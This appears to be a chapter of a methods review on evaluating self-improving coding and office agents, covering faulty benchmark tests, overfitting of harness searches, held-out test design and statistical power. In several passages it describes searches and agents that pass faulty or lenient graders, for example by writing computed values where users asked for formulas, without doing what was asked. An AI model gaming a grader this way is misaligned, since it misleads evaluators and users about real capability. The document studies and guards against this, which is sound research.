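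None of the audited benchmarks is much like SWE-bench, where the grader runs tests instead of comparing an answer with a reference. Running tests avoids most formatting problems, but the tests can be wrong.

### Faulty tests and memorized solutions in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found faulty tests that reject correct solutions in about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark even if all the unaudited tasks are sound. An agent that solved only the other 418 tasks would score 83.6%. When OpenAI published the audit in February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in six months.

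An agent can still pass a faulty task if its solution happens to take the form that the tests require. This makes high scores hard to interpret and lets a search overfit to the faulty tests, especially if the diagnosing model sees the private tests. That model may attribute a failure to the agent when the test caused it, and suggest changing the agent to fit the test.

Contamination, where a model has seen the test problems or their solutions in training, partly cancels out when a search compares agents, because they all use the same model. But a new prompt could help the model recall a published fix, and the search would then keep that prompt as an improvement. Testing on tasks created after the model was trained would expose this, but testing on other tasks from SWE-bench Verified might not, because the model may have memorized their solutions too.

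Researchers still use SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI advises moving to SWE-bench Pro. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) used it to test a harness that its search had developed on Terminal-Bench. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 82.0% to 83.8%, a gain of nine tasks. The higher score is about equal to the share of tasks with no known fault, so part of the gain could come from better guesses about what the tests check for.

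### Whether harness gains carry over to new tasks

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct negative result for coding harnesses in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. The starting harness had only a command-line tool. On the final test, the new harness raised the score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, did not change it with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score was 63.2% with both the starting harness and the new one.

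Wang, Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign of severe overfitting. Their other results suggest a simpler explanation, that the search produced little improvement in the first place. When they searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, the average score on a single attempt rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. They could also easily have missed the best harness when making the final choice, because a score on ten tasks has a standard error of about 15 points.

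They also compared the search with repeated attempts using the original harness. With five attempts per task, the original harness solved 82.0% of the tasks at least once, and the search solved 79.0%. Much of an apparent gain can therefore come from extra attempts if the test results for the reported tasks are available during the search.

Terminal-Bench may leave little for a harness to improve. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that a command-line tool and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks a model can solve, and that the remaining failures may lie with the model. They found much larger gains in long games. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, letting Claude Opus 4.8 revise its harness as it played raised the score from 43.3 to 77.5. But each harness was meant to adapt to one game. The result therefore doesn't show whether such changes help elsewhere.

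Xia and colleagues found that harnesses can generalize to new tasks and still fail on new benchmarks. They ran four earlier search methods on 120 legal tasks from a benchmark called Harvey LAB, then tested the results on 40 other Harvey tasks and on three other benchmarks of office and professional work. Scores are percentages, and the last column averages the three other benchmarks:

| Method | Search tasks | Other Harvey tasks | Other benchmarks |
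|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 39.7 |

All four methods kept most or all of their gain on new Harvey tasks (middle column), which doesn't fit well with Xia and colleagues' description of the danger as memorizing the training tasks. The methods seem to have adapted to the benchmark's general style of work or grading, and this adaptation showed up only in the tests on other benchmarks.

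Other searches have found improvements that carry over to new tasks. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) developed harnesses for small Qwen models on 48 travel-planning tasks and tested them on 72 others. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 4-billion-parameter model's score rose by 0.143 on the search tasks and 0.133 on the new ones. The 9-billion-parameter model's score rose more on the new tasks (0.119) than on the search tasks (0.056).

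The smaller model had often repeated the same action or run out of steps before delivering a plan. After the search, it delivered one on 90% of held-out tasks, up from 55%. Delivering a plan helps on almost any task, so there was little reason to expect the gain to be limited to the original 48 tasks. The search did not reduce the number of complete but poor plans.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine on other benchmarks and models

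Zhang and colleagues tested their best agents on other benchmarks and with other models:

| Search that produced the agent | Test | Model in the test | Starting agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, 200 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 24.5% |
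| Polyglot | Polyglot, all 225 tasks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, all 225 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The top two rows show that the SWE-bench agent did not depend on one model. They provide little evidence about overfitting to tasks, because the search used the same 200 tasks.

The third row is the strongest evidence that the search found general improvements. On Polyglot's 225 tasks, an agent that had never been selected on Polyglot came within four tasks of the agent from the Polyglot search. SWE-bench's private tests can't explain the gain either, because Polyglot has different tasks and tests.

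Transfer in the other direction was weak. The Polyglot agent solved about nine more SWE-bench tasks than the starting agent, which could be chance. Polyglot exercises mostly involve writing a single file, so getting better at editing a large project would have raised an agent's score less in that search.

Zhang and colleagues also interpret the bottom two rows as showing improvements that generalize across models. Each gain is only three tasks out of 225, compared with 37 for the same agent with o3-mini. The harness probably made up for weaknesses of o3-mini that the Claude models didn't share. This would be overfitting to a model rather than to a set of tasks, and testing on new tasks with o3-mini would not have revealed it.

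In another experiment, the search focused mainly on Polyglot's Python exercises. The resulting agent did slightly better on Python than the agent from the full search, but worse on the other languages. It still clearly beat the starting agent on languages the search had not used, so most of what it had learned was evidently not specific to Python.

### Screening changes during the search

Xia and colleagues' method, RRSI, tries to prevent overfitting during the search. A model called the critic reads each proposed change before testing and rejects any that contains task names, answers or other details specific to the benchmark. Screening before testing prevents a change that leaks answers from getting a high score, which would make later proposals copy it.

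The method also limits how many edits a candidate may combine, and lowers that limit over the run so that it becomes easier to tell which edit caused a gain. The proposer receives a record of earlier ideas and their results, and the program suggests removing components that have stopped producing gains.

To allow for noise, Xia and colleagues first test the unchanged harness several times and estimate a band δ. A candidate must then score at least

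best score so far − δ

This floor stops the search from getting worse through a series of small losses, but it does not by itself require a gain, so a change that makes no difference can easily pass. The Ladder is stricter because it ignores any result that doesn't beat the previous best by a margin.

A candidate whose gain over the current harness is larger than δ must also justify its cost. Its relative increase in tokens, ΔC, has to satisfy

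ΔC ≤ β₀ + β₁ × ΔS

where ΔS is the gain in score, β₀ is the increase allowed for a negligible gain, and β₁ is the extra allowance per point.

Xia and colleagues reran the search without some of these rules. The scores come from the same legal tasks and three outside benchmarks as before:

| Version | Search tasks | Other Harvey tasks | Other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
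| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| No rules | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| No limits on proposals | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 million |
| No limits on acceptance | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 million |
| All rules | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

The version that scores lowest on the search tasks, apart from the starting harness, scores highest on the other benchmarks. Someone choosing between these versions by search score alone would have picked the one with no rules. The comparison removes rules in groups, so it can't show how much the critic contributes. The critic would also miss a change that looks general but suits one benchmark's grader, such as "Write values instead of formulas", because it names no task and gives away no answer.

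### Changing the tasks or the evaluator

Rotating the tasks makes it harder for a search to adapt to any one of them, but it also makes comparisons over time noisier. In Hu and Tang's small experiment, using new tasks in every generation gave a smaller true gain than using a fixed set. A compromise is to rotate the tasks whose logs the proposer reads and keep a separate fixed set for selection, showing the proposer only its total scores. The search can still overfit to the fixed set through repeated selection.

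Rotating tasks does not fix a faulty grader. The spreadsheet fault affected formulas in every task, so a new sample from the same benchmark would have rewarded the same trick. It is better to repair the grader before the search. Zeng and colleagues' one-rule test takes little compute and helps show whether a repair is needed. If adding one suspicious change to the starting agent reproduces most of the gain, someone should check whether that change solves the tasks or only satisfies the grader.

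Even a repaired grader can accept answers that don't do what the user asked. Zeng and colleagues reran a harness search on SpreadsheetBench with the repaired grader. It compared values, so an agent could still pass by writing the computed number where the user had asked for a formula. Two of the models gained 11 to 13 points on tasks that asked for a formula, but only three to four on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the tasks evolve along with the agents so that the search no longer depends on a single objective. The evolving judge in *JET* gave better guidance than one with fixed criteria, so changing the evaluator can help a search find better programs. But it also makes scores from different times hard to compare. A later agent may score higher only because the tasks have become easier, and an evaluator that adapts to the agents may come to share their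 mistakes. Comparing early and late agents therefore still requires a common test that neither the agents nor the evaluator can influence.

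## Testing the chosen agent and reporting its gain

Researchers have to set up a common test of this kind before the search begins. If the search uses every task in a benchmark, that benchmark can no longer give an unbiased score, because the results on every task affected which agents survived.

### The procedure in order

1. Draw the reserved tasks at random before the search starts. Keep them away from the search and from the model that proposes changes.
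2. Write down the rule for choosing the final agent and the number of attempts per task in the final test.
3. Run the search, apply the rule, and freeze the chosen agent, including its code, prompts, model version and settings.
4. Run the frozen agent and the starting agent on all the reserved tasks, several times each and under the same conditions.
5. Report the difference between their average scores, with its uncertainty, whatever it turns out to be.

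A random draw can still put near-copies of a task on both sides of the split. After their experiments, Hu and Tang found 12 question texts that were in both their held-out TREC set and the pool used for the searches. Because the held-out set had 600 items, leaving those questions out changed their main TREC comparisons by no more than 0.2 points. The risk is greater on Polyglot, where the same exercise often appears in several languages, so it makes sense to draw by exercise there and reserve every language version of each one drawn.

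The starting agent needs fresh runs too, because its old score comes from other tasks and perhaps from other conditions. In Hu and Tang's planned study, the same model with the same starting instruction scored between 61.0% and 64.3% on the same 600 maths questions across runs made under different server loads. A drift of three points is as large as many published gains. Alternating between the two agents during the final test keeps such drift from favouring either one.

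*Phantom Gains* (2026), a study of models that train on their own output, recommends a further control, measuring the "gain" from a change that does nothing. For a coding agent, this means testing an unmodified copy of the starting agent as if it were the search's winner. The copy's measured gain shows how large a difference the test can produce by luck.

### How many tasks to reserve

Hu and Tang tested how well a small set of reserved items corrects the bias in a search's reported gain. They took 151 finished loops that had selected instructions using 16 items, and scored the starting and current instructions on items the loops had never used for selection. With 64 such items, the average bias fell from 10.8 points to zero. This took 128 extra evaluations per loop, a tenth of the number the loop had used.

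Individual estimates still had a root-mean-square error of 5.7 points. The true gain averaged only 6.2 points, so an unbiased estimate from 64 items often cannot show whether a particular loop improved anything.

Part of the 5.7 points comes from the yardstick, because Hu and Tang compared each estimate with the gain on 300 other held-out items. If v is the variance of the difference on one item and m is the number of reserved items, then

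error² = v/m + v/300

With v = 0.17, this matches the errors they report for 16, 32, 64 and 128 items to within about a tenth of a point. Without the yardstick's share of the error, the standard error is √(v/m), or 5.2 points for 64 items and 2.9 for 200. A 95% interval would extend about ten points either side of the estimate with 64 items and just under six with 200.

A coding agent's attempts vary more than these short answers, so repeated attempts are more useful. Write x_A and x_B for the two agents' chances of solving a given task. If each agent makes r attempts at each of m tasks, the standard error of the measured gain is

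√((ω² + w/r) / m)

Here ω² is the variance of x_B − x_A across tasks. The average of x_A(1 − x_A) + x_B(1 − x_B) is w, which measures the chance variation in one attempt by each agent. Extra attempts reduce only the second term.

The repeat runs by Bjarnason and colleagues imply a w of about 0.22 for two agents that solve roughly a third of SWE-bench Verified. If ω is 20 percentage points, the smallest gain the test can detect with 80% power is:

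| Reserved tasks | One attempt each | Three attempts each | Five attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 13 points | 11 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 9 points | 8 points |
| 200 | 10 points | 7 points | 6 points |
| 400 | 7 points | 5 points | 4 points |

For detecting a ten-point gain, 100 reserved tasks with three attempts each are about enough, and 200 leave some margin. Detecting a five-point gain takes around 360 tasks with three attempts each. Reserving that many from SWE-bench Verified would leave only 140 of its 500 tasks for the search, so it is better to take the reserved tasks from a second benchmark.

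Testing two agents three times each on 200 tasks takes 1,200 task runs, more than a quarter of the estimated total for the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench search. The budget therefore has to include the final test from the start.

### Why the reserved set works only once

Suppose a team tests its chosen agent on the reserved tasks, finds a disappointing gain, and resumes the search. If it later tests a new agent on the same tasks and reports the better result, it has used those tasks to help choose the agent, so the winner's curse applies to the scores on them too.

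Under the same assumptions as the table, if the team tests five equally good agents in turn on the same 200 tasks, the best measured gain will on average be about 3.0 points too high with one attempt per task and 2.0 points too high with three. Even with unlimited attempts, it would still be about 1.2 points too high, because some of the agents happen to suit those 200 tasks better than others.

Reporting only the latest result still gives a biased estimate of the gain if the team keeps searching until that result looks good. The bias is even greater if the team uses the logs of failed reserved tasks to plan the next change.

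A team that wants to continue after the final test can move the used tasks into the selection set and reserve new ones. If it wants to compare five finalists, it can name all five before running the test and report every result. Raising the confidence level of each interval from 95% to 99% then keeps the chance that at least one misses the true value to about 5%, but makes the intervals about 31% wider.

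### An example from search score to reported gain

Suppose a team reserves 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and searches on the other 300. The search tests 50 candidates in stages, using 200 of those 300 tasks for selection. The best candidate solves 112 of the selection tasks, or 56%, and the starting agent solved 80, or 40%. The search log shows a gain of 16 percentage points.

The team freezes the winning agent, then runs it and the starting agent three times on each reserved task. The starting agent succeeds in 246 of 600 attempts (41.0%) and the winner in 297 of 600 (49.5%). The measured gain is 8.5 percentage points, about half the gain recorded in the log.

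For the uncertainty, the team counts how many more times the winner solved each task than the starting agent did:

| Winner's successes minus starting agent's | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| −3 | 2 |
| −2 | 6 |
| −1 | 20 |
| 0 | 118 |
| +1 | 29 |
| +2 | 15 |
| +3 | 10 |

Dividing each difference by three gives the change in that task's success rate. The average change is 0.085, and the variance across tasks is 0.127. The standard error is therefore √(0.127/200) = 0.025, or 2.5 points, and the 95% interval is

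8.5 ± 1.96 × 2.5, or about 3.6 to 13.4 points

The calculation first averages the attempts at each task, so the sample size is 200 tasks, not 600 attempts. If tasks from the same project tend to succeed or fail together, the real interval is somewhat wider than the calculated one.

The team can report that the agent gained 8.5 points on 200 reserved tasks, with a 95% interval of 3.6 to 13.4, after a search over 50 candidates. The team should also report the 56% search score to show that it was inflated by 6.5 points. The interval applies to this agent on tasks like the reserved ones. It doesn't account for faults in a grader shared by the search and reserved tasks, or for how the result might differ if the search were run again.

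### Choosing among finalists after the search

Some teams prefer to keep several finalists and use the reserved tasks to help choose between them. They could use 100 reserved tasks to choose an agent and the other 100 to measure it, but the result would depend on which tasks were in each half. SIREN, the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, repeats the split many times and averages the results.

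SIREN starts when the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed. For each split, it scores the finalists on one part of the reserved tasks and turns the scores into weights. A finalist with score s_k (as a fraction) gets the weight

e^(s_k/T) / (sum of e^(s_l/T) over all finalists l)

where a smaller T puts more weight on the top scorer. SIREN then takes the weighted average of the finalists' scores on the other part of the tasks, so no task both sets the weights and measures the result within a split.

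SIREN accounts for the selection in its confidence interval by estimating each task's effect on the final figure, through both the measured scores and the weights. It then repeatedly assigns random weights to the tasks and measures how much the figure changes. This requires no new task runs or repeat of the search.

The setting T greatly affects the reported result for coding agents. The paper's main experiments use T = 1, which gives a finalist scoring 50% a weight of 52.5% and one scoring 40% a weight of 47.5%. The result is close to the plain average of the shortlist, so a team that plans to use only the top scorer would learn little about that agent. With T = 0.02, the better finalist gets over 99% of the weight. The mathematical guarantees assume many tasks and weights that change smoothly with the scores, so they become less dependable as T falls and the weighting approaches a strict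 choice of the top scorer.

SIREN's guarantees also treat the finished search and its shortlist as fixed, so they account for randomness in drawing the reserved tasks but not in the search itself. For a single frozen agent, the simpler paired test in the example is enough.

### Is the search method better than another?

An agent can beat its starting point even if the search method that found it is mediocre, because luck affects how well any single run turns out. Zeng and colleagues separate the question of whether the agent improved from whether the method is good by splitting the variance of a method's score into two parts.

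The evaluation noise, σ², is how much the score of one finished agent varies when researchers test it again. The run-to-run variance, τ², is how much the true quality of the final agent varies when they repeat the whole search. Only σ² matters for the gain of one frozen agent on a fixed set of tasks. A comparison of two methods involves both, because every new search produces a different agent. If each search runs once and its final agent takes the test once, the number of runs needed per method is

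N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

where Δ is the true difference between the methods, and 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for the 5% condition and 80% power.

Zeng and colleagues collected 171 published results, in which the median lead was 3.4 points and the middle half of the leads ranged from 1.2 to 6.6. None of the results included an estimate of variance, and only six were averaged over more than one run of the search. At the noise levels they measured, confirming a 3.4-point lead would take about 5 runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, 10 on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Confirming a 1.2-point lead on Terminal-Bench would take about 181 runs per method.

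They also simulated researchers comparing four methods on Terminal-Bench with one run each. The best method came first only 33% of the time, while a random pick would be right 25% of the time.

One search on Terminal-Bench used about 43 million tokens, so 23 searches would use around a billion per method before any final tests. Testing each final agent more times uses fewer tokens and gives part of the same precision. With M tests per agent, σ² in the formula becomes σ²/M. If σ is 3.7 points, close to the medians that Zeng and colleagues report for Terminal-Bench, eight tests per agent would reduce the number of searches needed from 23 to about seven.

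Retesting the final agents does little to help compare search methods when runs of the same method vary widely. Zeng and colleagues ran AHE, a method that rewrites harness code, at least eight times on SpreadsheetBench with GPT-5.4 nano. The standard deviation between runs was 12.2 points, compared with 1.9 for evaluation noise. With that much variation, detecting a 3.4-point lead would take over 200 runs, and retesting would barely reduce that number. Careful testing could still show whether a particular agent was worth using.

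Three runs are often too few to settle a question. In Hu and Tang's first three runs on Banking77 with 16 selection items, the smaller model lost an average of 5.4 points. In eight new runs, planned in advance, the loss was only 0.6 points. *Phantom Gains* recommends at least three runs scored on the same problems, and in one of its experiments the third run changed the conclusion.

### What the Darwin Gödel Machine's three runs measure

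Zhang and colleagues report an average of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points across their three Polyglot runs. They don't state which tasks they used for these scores, but they very likely used the search tasks. Scores of 38%, 42% and 42% on 50 tasks would give this mean and standard deviation, and the main run scored 38% on its search tasks. That run's agent scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark.

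The three scores therefore almost certainly come from the tasks that the search used to select agents, so all three are probably too high. If the other two agents also lost about seven points on the full benchmark, the three agents would average around 33% on it.

Three runs are also too few to estimate the spread precisely. If the scores follow a bell curve, a sample standard deviation of 2.3 points from three runs is consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 1.2 to 14.5 points. The 95% interval for the average search score runs from about 35% to 46%.

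The repeats help in comparing the full search with the weaker variants, each of which has one reported score on Polyglot. Given the three results, a fourth run of the full search should score between 29% and 52% with 95% probability. The variant in which the starting agent writes every modification scored 28.0%, just outside that range, and the one that always modifies the top scorer scored 30.0%, just inside it. So there is some evidence on Polyglot that self-modification helps, and weaker evidence that choosing parents more broadly does. Running the final agents from all the searches on the 175 unused Polyglot tasks would have tested both claims better.

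### Judging a published claim

Studies of self-improving LLM agents often leave out controls needed to rule out other explanations for a gain, according to an audit of 41 papers by Arce (2026), *Most self-improving LLM-agent papers fail two or more evaluation traps*, which Hu and Tang cite.

A reader can check most of the important points from a paper's methods section and appendices:

- How many tasks decided each promotion? The paper should also give the pass marks and say whether later scores include earlier results.
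- Which tasks did the search use more than once, and did the proposer see their logs? A "full benchmark" score may include the search tasks. If it does, the score on the remaining tasks is more informative.
- How many candidates did the search test? The count should include broken agents, abandoned runs and earlier versions of the experiment.
- Is there a held-out score for both the starting agent and the chosen one? Both should come from the same reserved tasks, with the number of attempts and an interval for the difference. The researchers should have chosen the agent before seeing these results.
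- What did the researchers repeat? Several tests of one agent support a claim about that agent. A claim about the search method needs several complete searches, with the final agent of each tested on held-out tasks.
- Did the competing methods have equal budgets? Equal numbers of task runs may not be enough. In Hu and Tang's comparison of GEPA with different validation sets, every run had 1,000 evaluations, but those with 16 validation items made 38 to 45 calls to the model that proposes changes, and those with 256 made only three to five. The paper should count proposals, tokens and final attempts as well, and should give the starting agent the same number of attempts per task as the agent it is compared with.
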